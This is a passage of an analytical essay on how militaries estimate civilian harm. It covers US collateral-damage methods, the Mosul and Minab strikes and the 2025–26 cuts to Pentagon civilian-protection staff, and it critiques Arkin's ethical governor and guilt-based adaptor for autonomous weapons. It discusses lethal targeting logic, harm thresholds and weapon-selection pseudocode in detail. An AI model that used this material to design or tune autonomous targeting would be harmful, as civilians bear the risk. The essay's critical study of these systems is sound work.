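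The Times interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials. The Israeli military acknowledged that its rules had changed but maintained that its methods had consistently been lawful, according to Country News' *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*. The monitoring group Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, as quoted in Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians*.

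The Pentagon dropped cut-off values in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily that it had found them neither effective nor useful. Chris Woods, the director of Airwars, disagreed and said that lower values led to less civilian harm, though the article gives no figures to support this. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a value of zero backfires because it prolongs the campaign, which gives an enemy like ISIS more time to commit atrocities.

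Gersten's experience suggests that the limit did little to restrain strikes. As deputy commander for operations against ISIS, he sometimes phoned Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, for permission to exceed it. Each time, Austin told him to do what he thought best. But having to make the call may have discouraged officers from proposing weaker cases, and nobody has published a count of the strikes they didn't request.

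### How estimates compare with outcomes

Nobody outside the US military can say how accurate its collateral damage estimates are, and probably nobody inside can either. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it was generally impractical to measure how much a particular estimation tool reduced casualties. Larry Lewis, who co-wrote a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff in 2010, strongly disagreed and said that predicted and actual harm differ. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeter, said that the military never checks predicted deaths against actual ones because it stopped investigating on the ground in 2015. His own team used old census figures for Iraq in 2003.

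Better checking could lead to more attacks as well as fewer. Commanders are holding back from strikes they could lawfully make if the estimates run too high, as Garlasco acknowledged, and approving strikes they would otherwise reject if the estimates run too low.

#### Mosul, 2017

On 17 March 2017, US forces bombed two snipers on the second floor of a building in western Mosul. The bomb killed the snipers and set off explosives that ISIS had planted there. More than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days, and the officer who approved the strike did not know that civilians were inside. Matthew Isler, who led the investigation, concluded that the officer would have refused the strike if he had known.

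The method excludes unseen people and secondary explosions, and this building involved both. Defense Daily judged that Additional Protocol I would not have made the strike illegal, but that is right only if the commander had taken every feasible precaution. Reports made before the strike disagreed about whether the risk to civilians was high, so the judgment is less certain than the article suggests.

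#### Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, a missile hit an elementary school in Minab. President Trump blamed Iran, but Amnesty International concluded that US forces were responsible. Unnamed defence officials quoted in Recently Heard's *A Tragedy In Iran Might Persuade Hegseth To Change Course* said Iran's military had once occupied the building. They said US intelligence had recorded its conversion into a school, but that this information never reached the strike's planners.

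If that account is correct, a better model of blast or occupancy would not have saved the children. An analyst who believes a building is purely military does not count the people inside as civilians, so the estimate could have been low even if the school was full.

The death toll varies even in reports sympathetic to the victims. Allam's *The US built a blueprint to avoid civilian war casualties* (ProPublica, March 2026) reports that Iranian health officials counted more than 165 dead. *When Weddings Become Battlefields, the Laws of War Begin to Fray* (Common Dreams) cites Amnesty's count of 156, including 120 children. In *Americans deserve answers about civilian casualties in Iran* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), a former Pentagon adviser put the toll at 175 or more and noted that Iran's internet shutdown made independent checks difficult. An independent count is therefore not necessarily accurate,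 though the differences here are small compared with the error that led to the strike.

#### Official and independent counts

Crawford (2016) reported that in January 2016, after about 7,400 strikes on ISIS in Iraq and Syria, the United States acknowledged 15 civilian deaths. That is about one death for every 490 strikes. BuzzFeed News put the figure for US strikes in Afghanistan in 2015 at one for every four. The wars were different, and a single disastrous strike can dominate a year's total, but a difference of more than a hundredfold is hard to attribute to greater care alone. The United States later admitted to 14 more incidents in its campaign against ISIS.

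The official count for 2025 came closer to the independent one, but a wide gap remained. The Pentagon acknowledged 153 civilians killed and 243 injured in its air campaign in Yemen, while Airwars counted at least 258 killed, almost 70% more, according to CBS News' *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says* (2026). The Pentagon's investigators visited no sites and interviewed no witnesses. In *2025 Civilian Casualties Report Reveals U.S. Civilian Protection Gaps*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Zahn (2026) found that the military had still not accounted for dozens of victims.

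Definitions also affect the totals. The Pentagon's figure leaves out everyone killed in US strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Whether those people belong in a civilian count depends on their legal status, which visiting more sites would not settle.

A force may also fail to collect the data. In Afghanistan, US-led troops were expected to record casualties in battle damage assessments, which estimate the effects of an attack, but they received little guidance on how to do so. *Calibrating violence*, an academic study of casualty counting, describes the resulting figures as often incomplete and inaccurate, which left commanders unable to answer outside reports with their own numbers. In 2008 General David McKiernan created a unit to track civilian casualties.

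### Deaths, injuries, buildings and later effects

The cut-off value in the 2015 instruction is a number of casualties, which includes the injured as well as the dead. News reports often describe it as the number of civilians a force may kill. Including the injured can more than double a figure. By the Pentagon's count, the campaign in Yemen caused 153 deaths but 396 casualties. Anyone comparing a prediction with an outcome needs to know whether each number is for deaths or casualties.

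Property damage counts legally as collateral damage even if nobody is hurt, but it is not part of the casualty estimate, so an empty library and an empty shed would both add zero. At level 4, the analyst uses damage to nearby buildings mainly to judge the danger to the people inside.

Later effects are the hardest to include. The instruction requires separate assessments for some of them, such as chemical plumes, floods from damaged dams, and contaminated air, food or water. But a strike that threatens a civilian power line is still rated "5 low" if the analyst cannot find a way to spare the line and nothing else civilian is at risk, because the method covers people close to the explosion but not people who depend on the electricity.

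Suppose a strike on a military radio mast kills no one in the blast but cuts power to a town. The water pumps stop, and the hospital's generator runs out of fuel four days later. The casualty estimate leaves out a patient who dies on the fifth day, and the official count probably does too. The treaty does not say that incidental harm must be immediate, so a commander who could foresee the blackout has reason to consider that patient. But the further an effect is from the explosion, the harder it is to predict and to attribute to one attack. The harm categories in Arkin's prototype also omit such effects.

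### The US reforms and their reversal

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response plan to correct many of these weaknesses. Allam reported that the plan called for mapping civilians' locations in real time and analysing the risks to them in depth before an attack. About 200 people worked on it, including some 30 at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence and others with the regional commands.

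Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth polled senior commanders in early 2025 on cutting the programme. None supported eliminating it, according to ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (2026). Nine chose the mildest option offered, a 65% cut in staff, and two asked to keep the whole programme. Central Command, which wanted to keep all 16 of its specialists, warned in a memo that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets, the cause of most incidents according to the 2015 instruction.

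Hegseth cut the programme anyway. In July 2026, *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (Turse, 2026), published in The Intercept, reported that the Pentagon had also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. The Center had shrunk from 40 people to nine and Central Command's team to one, according to The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War*. A defence official claimed that Palantir's Maven Smart System software gave civilians a "better layer of protection". The article cites no test of that claim. Software can search records faster than a person, but it would still need an up-to-date record that a barracks had become a school.

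Current and former officials told ProPublica that the original programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths. Some of them had worked on it, and their claim cannot be tested. The Central Command memo is stronger evidence because it predates the wars in Yemen and Iran, and its writers had no failure to explain.

The Pentagon's inspector general found in spring 2026 that the cuts may have broken laws meant to protect civilians, Recently Heard reported. *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* (Allam and Rose, 2026) reports that in September the United States sent no delegation to a meeting at NATO headquarters of a civilian-protection group it had co-founded. By then the Pentagon was considering restoring up to half of the posts it had cut. The proposal was awaiting Hegseth's signature, and an official said no final decision had been made.

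## How does the governor weigh expected harm?

Under the US method, an analyst estimates the harm and a commander decides whether the attack is worth that harm, but Arkin's governor has to do both. Its collateral damage estimator runs after an attack has passed the prohibitions and obligations. The estimator's design draws on an old idea in moral philosophy about harm that a person foresees but does not intend.

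### Double effect and double intention

The principle of double effect holds that a person may sometimes cause serious harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means to that end. Philosophers credit it to the theologian Thomas Aquinas, who used it to defend killing in self-defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* illustrates it with two bombers. The terror bomber kills civilians to weaken the enemy's resolve, so his plan depends on their deaths. The tactical bomber attacks a military target knowing that the blast will kill civilians nearby, but his plan would work just as well if they escaped. Under the principle, the terror bombing is wrong but the tactical bombing can be permissible, even if both kill the same number of people.

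Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008), in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Navy's research office, list four conditions:

1. The act is not wrong in itself. Killing combatants in wartime meets this condition.
2. The good effect comes directly from the act and not from the bad effect. An attack that wins by terrorising civilians fails here.
3. The good effect is desirable enough to compensate for the bad one.
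4. The attacker foresees the bad effect but does not intend it.

They point out that without a principle like this, protecting civilians would require pacifism, because no army can guarantee a war without civilian casualties.

The third condition of double effect covers the weighing, but it is the vaguest condition and gives engineers no number to use. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy say it requires only that the good outweigh the bad, and that some other principle has to explain why a particular good is enough.

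In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the political philosopher Michael Walzer argues that attackers must intend both to hit the target and to reduce the foreseeable harm to civilians, even at some risk to themselves. Arkin calls this the principle of double intention and adopts it for the governor. A crew that bombs from a safe height and regrets the civilian deaths may satisfy double effect, but Walzer would also ask whether it could have flown lower to reduce them.

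He does not specify how much lower. Lin and colleagues ask whether soldiers with precision weapons, accurate to within a few feet from long range, must still close in and fight at greater personal risk to spare a few more civilians. Walzer relies on due care, an idea from liability law that does not specify a distance or a hit rate.

Arkin expects robots to do better than soldiers here because a robot has no life to protect. His design allows a robot to cause incidental deaths, but nobody can excuse them as self-defence. This advantage is real but limited, because the sacrifices Walzer calls for include giving up some military benefit as well as taking risks. With an unmanned drone, sparing civilians may well mean a lower chance of destroying the target. That loss falls on the commander, who is no more willing to accept it because the robot has no life to protect.

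### What the estimator calculates

Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, treat harm mainly as a matter of distance. Each simulated weapon has one radius within which it damages buildings, another within which it causes casualties among combatants, and a third for non-combatants. It also has a likelihood of neutralising each type of target. The group made up all the figures, including these for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

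| Simulated weapon (hypothetical figures) | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Structural damage radius | Combatant radius | Non-combatant radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 0.5 ft | 1 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 10 ft | 20 ft |
| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 500 ft | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft |

The table names real weapons, but its numbers are placeholders. In every row the non-combatant radius is twice the combatant radius, so the estimator counts a civilian as a casualty at distances where it would not count a soldier. The bomb is 4.5 times as likely as the missile to neutralise the convoy, but it endangers civilians over an area 10,000 times as large. On these figures, the choice of weapon affects civilians far more than any adjustment of the aim.

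For each possible release position, the estimator predicts the weapon's structural damage and the casualties among non-combatants, combatants and friendly forces, then combines them into a score called "carnage". Arkin's group describe the calculation as utilitarian but give no weights, so a reader cannot tell how much damage to a building equals one injury, or whether a friendly soldier counts for the same as a civilian. If friendly casualties count for more, the estimator will shift risk from soldiers to civilians, which is the reverse of what Walzer intended with double intention.

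The score is also broader than collateral damage in the legal sense, because it includes harm to the enemy. Taken literally, the estimator would rate a position as better if attacking from it killed fewer of the targeted soldiers. The group may not have used it that way in practice. Their account of the convoy scenario compares positions by expected non-combatant casualties, and Arkin and colleagues later exclude enemy combatants when they define collateral damage for the ethical adaptor.

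The calculation has three possible outcomes:

- **Every option breaks a prohibition.** For example, any available weapon would damage a nearby hospital. The governor blocks the attack.
- **Some options break no prohibition, but all of them would cause too much harm for a target of this importance.** The governor blocks the attack.
- **At least one option passes both tests.** The governor permits the attack with the weapon and release position that the estimator has selected.

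### The table of tolerated harm

To decide how much harm is too much, the governor compares the estimate with the target's military necessity, the prototype's priority scale from 1 to 5. Arkin's group set the limits in this table, whose values are also hypothetical:

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
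| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 5 (highest) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The report does not define the boundaries between low, medium and high harm, and the table gives no guidance on setting them. One expected death might be low or medium, and for a target of necessity 2 that difference determines whether the attack goes ahead. Anyone who defined low harm as "fewer than two expected deaths" would be judging how many civilian deaths were acceptable in attacking a target of that kind.

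Levels 3 and 4 have identical entries, so the five levels produce only four different policies. Level 5 is a more serious problem because it permits high harm, which has no upper limit, so no number of expected civilian deaths would be enough on its own to stop an attack on a top-priority target. The law makes no such exception, however valuable the target. A prohibition, such as the one protecting hospitals, could still stop the attack, but the published examples include no such rule for homes. A simple fix would be to cap the permitted harm in every row.

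The table also applies to each attack separately. It could allow a drone that meets ten small convoys in a day to cause low harm ten times, because it doesn't account for the total.

### The most effective weapon comes first

Arkin's group say that the estimator maximises the likelihood of neutralising the target while minimising collateral damage. The two aims often conflict, and the group's pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English) shows which one takes priority:

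1. Select the most effective weapon for this target and setting.
2. Go through every release position from which it would neutralise the target, and ignore any that breaks a prohibition.
3. Calculate the carnage for each remaining position and keep the lowest.
4. If the target's necessity justifies that much harm, stop and return the weapon and position.
5. If it does not, or if every position breaks a prohibition, switch to a less effective weapon and start again. When no weapons remain, report failure.

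The search finds the least harmful release position for each weapon it evaluates, but it stops at the first weapon that produces an acceptable result, without checking whether the next one would do less harm. Suppose that weapon A has a 90% chance of destroying a target and would injure two civilians from its least harmful release position, while weapon B has an 85% chance and would injure nobody. If two injuries are within the table's limit, the governor selects A and never evaluates B.

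Walzer's principle favours B in this invented case, because a slightly lower chance of success is the kind of sacrifice he wants attackers to accept. The legal duty to choose weapons that minimise civilian harm also favours B. The group describe their first choice as the "most effective yet humane" weapon, but the pseudocode doesn't test separately for humaneness at that step.

Choosing the weapon with the lowest carnage would not solve the problem either. On the prototype's figures, that rule would tend to choose the chain gun, which has a 2% chance of stopping the convoy, and repeated failed attacks can endanger people too. A better search would score all the weapons and then weigh harm against the chance of success, but somebody would have to decide how much chance of success the force should give up to spare one civilian.

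A related gap is that the necessity table doesn't account for how likely the attack is to work. The military advantage a commander can anticipate depends partly on the chance of success. A convoy that justifies some risk to civilians when the attack has a 90% chance of stopping it may not justify the same risk at 2%. But the necessity level is tied to the target, so that level and the amount of harm the governor tolerates stay the same when the search moves to a weaker weapon.

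The published pseudocode also has a small error. The test in step 4 uses the carnage from the last position examined instead of the lowest carnage found. A program that followed it literally could skip a weapon that had an acceptable position. The error may be only in the write-up and not in the software.

### The convoy scenario

The second scenario in the 2009 report shows how the estimator works. The simulated drone, carrying four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs, finds an enemy convoy inside its second mission zone. There is a hospital a short distance to the west, a heavily populated apartment building to the north, and a stationary taxi to the south. The behavioural controller proposes an attack.

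None of the prohibitions is true at this stage. The prototype evidently did not treat the convoy as close enough to the hospital to rule out every attack, as it did with the soldiers in the cemetery. An obligation, "Enemy convoys must be engaged", is true, so the proposal goes to the estimator. The estimator starts with the bomb, the more effective of the two weapons on board, and tries different release positions:

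| What the bomb would affect | Allowed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital | No | A prohibition from the laws of war protects it, whatever the target's importance |
| The apartment building | No | The damage would exceed what the convoy's necessity justifies |
| The taxi, but neither building | Yes | Expected casualties are low enough for the convoy's necessity |

The governor forbids damaging the hospital however important the convoy is, but it protects the apartment building only because the convoy's necessity is too low. If the convoy had a necessity of 5, the table would permit even high harm to the residents.

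The accepted attack may kill the people in the taxi. Arkin's group acknowledge this and explain that no release position would avoid non-combatant casualties completely. Under the invented radii, the bomb has to land within 1,000 feet of the convoy to neutralise it, and it can hurt civilians up to 2,000 feet from where it lands. Any strike that neutralises the convoy therefore endangers everyone within 1,000 feet of it. The estimator can move the impact away from the buildings, because the radius for structural damage is only 500 feet, but not far enough to spare a taxi near the convoy.

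If the apartment building stood within 1,000 feet of the convoy, its residents were also in the danger area, even though the building would not be damaged. Yet the group predict low casualties and mention only the taxi's occupants. It is unclear from the report whether the building was further away or the estimator did not count people inside undamaged buildings.

The explanation that nothing could spare the taxi is also true only if the drone uses the bomb. The drone had missiles too, and by the prototype's figures a missile would hurt no civilian more than 20 feet from the point of impact. The missile would have had only a 20% chance of stopping the convoy, so a commander might reasonably have rejected it. But under the pseudocode nobody makes that comparison, because the search ended when the bomb produced an acceptable result, before it reached the missile.

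The search also does not vary the time of the attack. Lin and colleagues give the example of attacking a military base late at night, when the fewest non-combatants are there. The customary law of war also requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances prevent it. The estimator varies the weapon, the targeting pattern and the release position, but it cannot warn the taxi driver or wait for him to leave. In a real attack, a warning might let the convoy escape, and under double intention the attacker should consider that risk too.

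The report is inconsistent about how important the convoy was. Its description of the mission rates the targets' necessity as relatively low, with a value of 2, but its account of the attack calls the necessity moderate. If moderate means 3, the table allows medium harm as well as low harm. If the designers had counted one or two deaths in a taxi as medium harm, the attack would be forbidden at level 2 and permissible at level 3. The report does not define medium harm either, so readers cannot check from the published table whether the governor reached the right result.

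### Can software judge proportionality?

The governor can't approve the attack on the convoy without a moral judgment about whether destroying two to four enemy vehicles is worth the lives of the people in a taxi. Many critics of autonomous weapons argue that no program can make that judgment.

One argument is that civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit. Civilian harm consists of deaths, injuries and damaged property, while military advantage might be a blocked road or a weakened army. Arkin's table avoids this problem by sorting both into categories, but someone still has to decide which categories of harm match which categories of advantage.

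The military advantage of destroying a convoy also depends on whether the force could stop it in some other way, whether another opportunity will arise, how the enemy will respond, and what the commander is trying to achieve in the wider campaign. If the convoy is carrying fuel to a garrison that surrendered an hour ago, the attack gains almost nothing, even though the trucks look the same from above. A drone would need information about the surrender and a way to work out how it changes the value of the attack.

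The legal standard is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available, not whether the attacker applied a formula correctly. Asaro's argument that the law requires human judgement also applies here.

#### The replies

The least force that will destroy a target may still cause excessive harm. Lin and colleagues write that, after testing, it is easy to imagine robots performing at least as well as humans in using no more force than necessary. But if the only way to stop the convoy were to destroy the apartment building, destroying it would count as the minimum force. Software may be good at finding the least harmful means to a fixed goal, but proportionality also requires deciding whether to give up the goal.

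Lawyers have relied more on dividing the work between people and machines. The military lawyer Michael Schmitt disagreed with Human Rights Watch's report *Losing Humanity* and opened his response with the maxim "A sword is never a killer, it is a tool in the killer's hands." If a weapon is only a tool, the commander can weigh harm against advantage before sending it out, and the weapon has to stay within the limits the commander has set. *Out of the loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) examines autonomous weapons under the law of armed conflict.

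A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, develops this division of labour in a disagreement with another writer, Wuschka. Both accept that artificial intelligence could not, when they wrote, reason as people do, and that commanders therefore could not delegate the proportionality analysis to a weapon. Wuschka concludes that any use of an autonomous weapon would break the law. The post disagrees, arguing that the commander who authorises an attack is responsible for the analysis, not the soldier who carries it out. A soldier can lawfully fire on a commander's orders without repeating the whole analysis, so if a weapon cannot do the analysis, that does not by itself make using it unlawful.

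Arkin's table fits this reply well. People would set each target's necessity and the limits on harm, and the estimator would compare its forecast with those values. But the commander's judgement may not stay valid for long. A commander who approves a strike on a particular convoy knows roughly what it will achieve, while one who fills in a table in the morning is judging targets that the drone has not found yet. The governor rebuilds its evidence about the surroundings on every cycle, but the 2009 report describes no step that revises a target's necessity when the wider situation changes. In the example of the surrendered garrison, the governor would attack the convoy because of a value that had been right an hour earlier. Short missions, small zones and limits that expire would reduce the risk, but also some of the independence that makes such a drone useful.

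Defenders can also point out that the law lets human commanders judge proportionality without a formula. This refutes one version of the objection, that a decision without a formula must be arbitrary. But it is a weaker defense of the governor, which cannot compare harm with advantage until somebody has given it thresholds. Commanders may often judge badly, but they can decide without a formula, take account of something nobody anticipated, and explain the decision to an investigator afterwards.

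#### Which premises survive

Software may be able to apply the rule in some cases even though harm and advantage share no unit, because people can still agree on extreme cases. Killing a hundred civilians to destroy one truck is excessive, for example, and a program could enforce a limit that ruled it out. But without a common unit, people have to choose where to set the limit. Testing can show whether the estimator predicts deaths accurately, but it cannot prove that the chosen limit is correct.

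The strongest point against Arkin's prototype is that military advantage depends on the wider campaign, while the prototype reduces it to one number per target. Better cameras would not help, because the missing information is often far from the target. Up-to-date reports from headquarters would help with simple cases such as the surrender, but a person would still have to tell the software how much the news reduced the convoy's value.

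The argument that weighing harm requires a reasonable commander's judgement succeeds against a weapon that does all the weighing itself. It is weaker against a weapon that enforces recent, specific limits set by a commander, provided those limits reflect a judgement about the attacks the weapon will make. A table of limits that a software company wrote and left unchanged for years would not meet that condition. Anyone who believes, as Asaro does, that a person must judge each attack will reject any such table.

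The dispute largely disappears in the column of Arkin's table where expected collateral damage is zero. There is no harm to weigh against the advantage, and every level of necessity permits the attack. A governor restricted to that column would not have to judge proportionality, although it would still have to predict harm correctly and find the people whom the US method misses. It could refer every other case to a commander, who would see the estimate and the alternatives. In the convoy scenario, such a governor would have rejected the bomb, then considered a missile, and referred any attack that put the people in the taxi at risk to a commander.

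## What happens when the harm exceeds the estimate?

The governor's harm estimate can be wrong, and the governor does not check it after the attack. The ethical adaptor checks it and withdraws weapons if the actual harm exceeds the estimate. Arkin and Ulam introduced the prototype in *An ethical adaptor* (2009). The 2012 account by Arkin and colleagues includes the formula and a worked case.

The adaptor keeps a running score that its designers call guilt. Arkin and colleagues clarify in a footnote that the word refers to a number in the software, not a feeling. In the psychology they draw on, guilt, unlike shame, concerns a particular act rather than the whole person, and people who feel guilty often change what they do next. Arkin's *Moral Emotions for Robots* similarly describes the adaptor's purpose as making the harmful event less likely to happen again.

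### Comparing the forecast with the outcome

After each weapon release, the robot makes a battle damage assessment from its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. It estimates the harm in three categories: non-combatant casualties, friendly casualties and damage to civilian structures. (Friendly casualties are not collateral damage in the legal sense, but the adaptor counts them as such.) For each category i, the adaptor subtracts the predicted harm d̂<sub>i</sub> from the observed harm d<sub>i</sub> and compares the difference with a threshold t<sub>i</sub>:

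d<sub>i</sub> − d̂<sub>i</sub> > t<sub>i</sub>

If the harm exceeds the estimate by more than the threshold, the guilt score rises. With a threshold of zero for non-combatants, one unpredicted casualty is enough to raise it. The score also rises when operators or other friendly personnel criticise the robot's conduct.

This test detects only harm that exceeds the estimate. In the convoy scenario, the governor approved an attack after estimating that it might kill the people in a taxi. If they died and nobody else did, the harm would match the estimate, and the adaptor would not react. Ten such attacks in a day would leave the score at zero. The designers may have wanted foreseen deaths to count a little, because their table of weights assigns a small amount of guilt to any non-combatant casualty. But in their description of the procedure, the score rises only after an underestimate.

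A pessimistic forecast can therefore keep the adaptor from triggering. If the estimator always predicted heavy casualties, the outcome would rarely be worse than the forecast. For most targets this wouldn't matter, because the governor would block the attack. But the governor's table permits high harm for targets of the highest necessity, so an inflated forecast for one of those targets would neither block the attack nor trigger the adaptor.

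### The guilt formula

Arkin's group adapted the formula from a psychological model that Smits and De Boeck published in 2003. The original estimates the probability P<sub>ij</sub> that person i will feel guilty in situation j:

ln[P<sub>ij</sub> / (1 − P<sub>ij</sub>)] = a<sub>j</sub>(β<sub>j</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>)

Here β<sub>j</sub> (beta) is the situation's power to cause guilt, θ<sub>i</sub> (theta) is the person's guilt threshold and a<sub>j</sub> is a weight for the situation. When β<sub>j</sub> equals θ<sub>i</sub>, the person is as likely as not to feel guilty. The adaptor uses the same right-hand side, but as the number of points to add to the robot's score:

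Guilt<sub>ij</sub> = a<sub>j</sub>(β<sub>j</sub> − θ<sub>i</sub>)

To get β<sub>j</sub>, the adaptor multiplies four components by their weights, adds them up, and adds a further term for operators' input. The weights in the demonstration are hypothetical:

| Component | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | Infinite |
| Non-combatant casualties | 1 |
| Non-combatant casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 50 |
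| Damage to civilian structures beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 25 |

The scaling factor a<sub>j</sub> depends on the importance of the mission. It is 1 for low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.

The formula comes from a psychological model of when people feel guilty, which gives no basis for deciding how many points a death should add to a robot's score. Arkin and colleagues say that they assigned the weights arbitrarily. The infinite weight for friendly casualties has the largest effect. One friendly casualty disables every weapon immediately, even on the most important mission, because halving an infinite score leaves it infinite. A non-combatant casualty by itself adds one point at most. Walzer's principle of double intention would not support weighting friendly casualties above non-combatant ones in this way.

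### The published case

An unmanned helicopter patrols between two zones with guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. Each weapon is in its own class with its own guilt threshold, and the most destructive class has the lowest threshold. When the helicopter's guilt score passes a threshold, it loses that class of weapon for the rest of the mission. At 100 points it loses all its weapons. As with the governor, all the values are placeholders.

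In the first zone, the robot bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian casualties and no excessive structural damage. Ground forces then discover that the bomb killed two non-combatants, and the robot detects that it badly damaged a civilian building. The adaptor treats each underestimate as an error of one step, from no harm to low harm. The mission has medium necessity, so the calculation is:

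0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75

The published version also contains a term for friendly casualties, which is zero multiplied by infinity. That product is undefined in ordinary arithmetic, so the software needs a rule that treats it as zero. The robot's threshold θ and the operators' term do not appear, which implies both were zero.

The new score disables the bombs, though the designers do not give the threshold it passed. In the second zone the robot has to use missiles, and again it causes more non-combatant casualties than it predicted. This time the score reaches the maximum and the robot loses all its weapons.

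Arkin and colleagues do not show the second calculation, but the weights indicate what would have disarmed the robot completely. It was 42.25 points short. If it had underestimated non-combatant casualties by one step and damaged no buildings, six casualties would have brought the score to 99.75, and a seventh would have disarmed it. Fewer casualties would have been enough if the underestimate had been larger or a building had been damaged.

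The number of deaths has little effect on the score. The two deaths in the first attack account for 1.5 of the 57.75 points, and the rest comes from the two errors in the forecast. If the bomb had killed five people and the designers had still classed that as low harm, the score would have been 60.

The case also departs from the table of weights, which defines excess harm as harm beyond what the target's necessity allows. The calculation instead uses harm beyond what the robot predicted. The governor allows low harm for any target of necessity 2 or more. Read literally, the table would therefore set both excess components to zero for a target of middling importance, and the attack would add 1.5 points instead of 57.75.

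### Why the score only rises

The guilt score does not fall during a mission as time passes or after a run of accurate forecasts. Arkin and colleagues wanted the robot to become steadily less destructive when outcomes are uncertain or forecasts fail. If the score fell, the robot could regain the use of its bombs before anyone had found out why the first attack went wrong.

Once the score reaches the maximum, the robot may not use lethal force for as long as it is in the field, though it can still carry out reconnaissance. It regains the use of its weapons only after people have reviewed the mission, unless an operator overrides the adaptor and takes responsibility for doing so.

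The review could also produce new prohibitions for the governor, to prevent the same mistake on later missions. The group had designed this step but not built it. The prototype therefore disarms a robot without correcting the estimator that failed, and after a reset the robot could make the same bad forecast with all its weapons available.

### Weaknesses of the design

The adaptor acts only after people have been harmed. In the published case, two non-combatants die before it does anything, and the robot then harms more people with a weapon that the adaptor left available. A simpler rule would suspend every weapon after the first unpredicted civilian death until a person had reviewed the attack. This rule would need no weights and would have prevented the second engagement. It would also disarm some robots whose forecasts were sound, since an event with a 1% chance sometimes happens.

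Taking away the largest weapon should reduce harm if the robot failed to notice people near the target, because a smaller weapon should harm fewer of them next time. It helps less if the robot mistook civilians for soldiers, because it could make the same mistake with a missile.

The score also depends on someone finding the victims. In the published case, ground forces discovered the deaths, while the robot detected only the damaged building. Without the ground forces' report, the calculation would have been 0.75 × 25, or 18.75 points. Real armed forces often undercount civilian deaths even with people on the ground, and a drone operating alone over a remote area would have less evidence.

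Importance reduces the reaction as well. Here is the first attack again, with each of the three scaling factors:

| Military necessity of the mission | Scaling factor | Score after the first attack | Attacks with this outcome needed to reach 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 77 | 2 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 57.75 | 2 |
| High | 0.5 | 38.5 | 3 |

On the high-necessity mission, the robot could keep some of its weapons until six non-combatants had died, compared with four on the others. Arkin and colleagues intended this and describe significant collateral damage as acceptable on high-priority missions without a large rise in guilt. But the governor already permits more predicted harm when the target is important, and the adaptor then discounts unpredicted harm when the mission is important. An unexpected death is evidence that the robot's forecasts are unreliable, however important the mission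 is. Disarming a robot has more serious consequences on an important mission, but that is a reason to ask a commander whether to continue rather than to record a smaller error.

Arkin and colleagues reply that a robot that can disable its weapons after unexpected events is better than one with no such mechanism. They also suggest that designers could set the parameters through simulation or machine learning. The first claim is reasonable, because the adaptor can withdraw weapons but never authorise an attack, but it does not show that the adaptor is better than the simpler rule. Simulation could show how often each set of weights would disarm a robot, but people would still have to decide how many unexpected deaths to accept before disarming it.

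### Guilt scores in later systems

Arkin hoped to extend the work to compassion, empathy and remorse in robots that care for children or older people. *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI* (Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner, 2019) describes a project on robots that must reconcile conflicting answers from different ethical theories. Two newer, non-military systems also use a score called guilt.

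#### Mechanical Conscience

Batzorig, Ganbold and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanical Conscience*, propose a filter in the same position as Arkin's governor. At each time step t, the filter measures how far an action departs from a set of norms and adds up the violations, weighted by importance, to give a deviation D<sub>t</sub>. It then looks for an action close to the original that has a lower deviation. "Mechanical guilt" is the running total over T steps:

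G<sub>T</sub> = Σ γ<sup>t</sup>D<sub>t</sub>, summed from t = 0 to T

The discount γ (gamma) is at most 1. If it is 1, a violation counts the same whenever it occurs. If it is 0.95, a violation at step 100 counts about 0.6% as much as the same violation at the start. Discounting makes sense in planning, where distant consequences are uncertain, but it is poorly suited to recording what a system has done, because a late violation would barely count.

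Batzorig and colleagues contrast their method with Arkin's governor, which judges actions one at a time. Arkin's adaptor is more similar, since it also keeps a total across the mission. The main difference is that the adaptor uses its total to switch weapons off, whereas mechanical guilt is a signal for human overseers, and past guilt does not make the filter stricter.

They tested the filter on four simulated agents moving to separate goals in a shared space, over 200 episodes:

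| Version | Time steps with a near-collision | Tasks completed | Guilt relative to no filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 18.7% | 96.4% | 1.00 |
| Norms for each agent alone | 17.9% | 95.8% | 0.92 |
| Norms for pairs of agents added | 3.1% | 92.2% | 0.18 |
| Norms for the whole group added | 2.4% | 91.5% | 0.13 |

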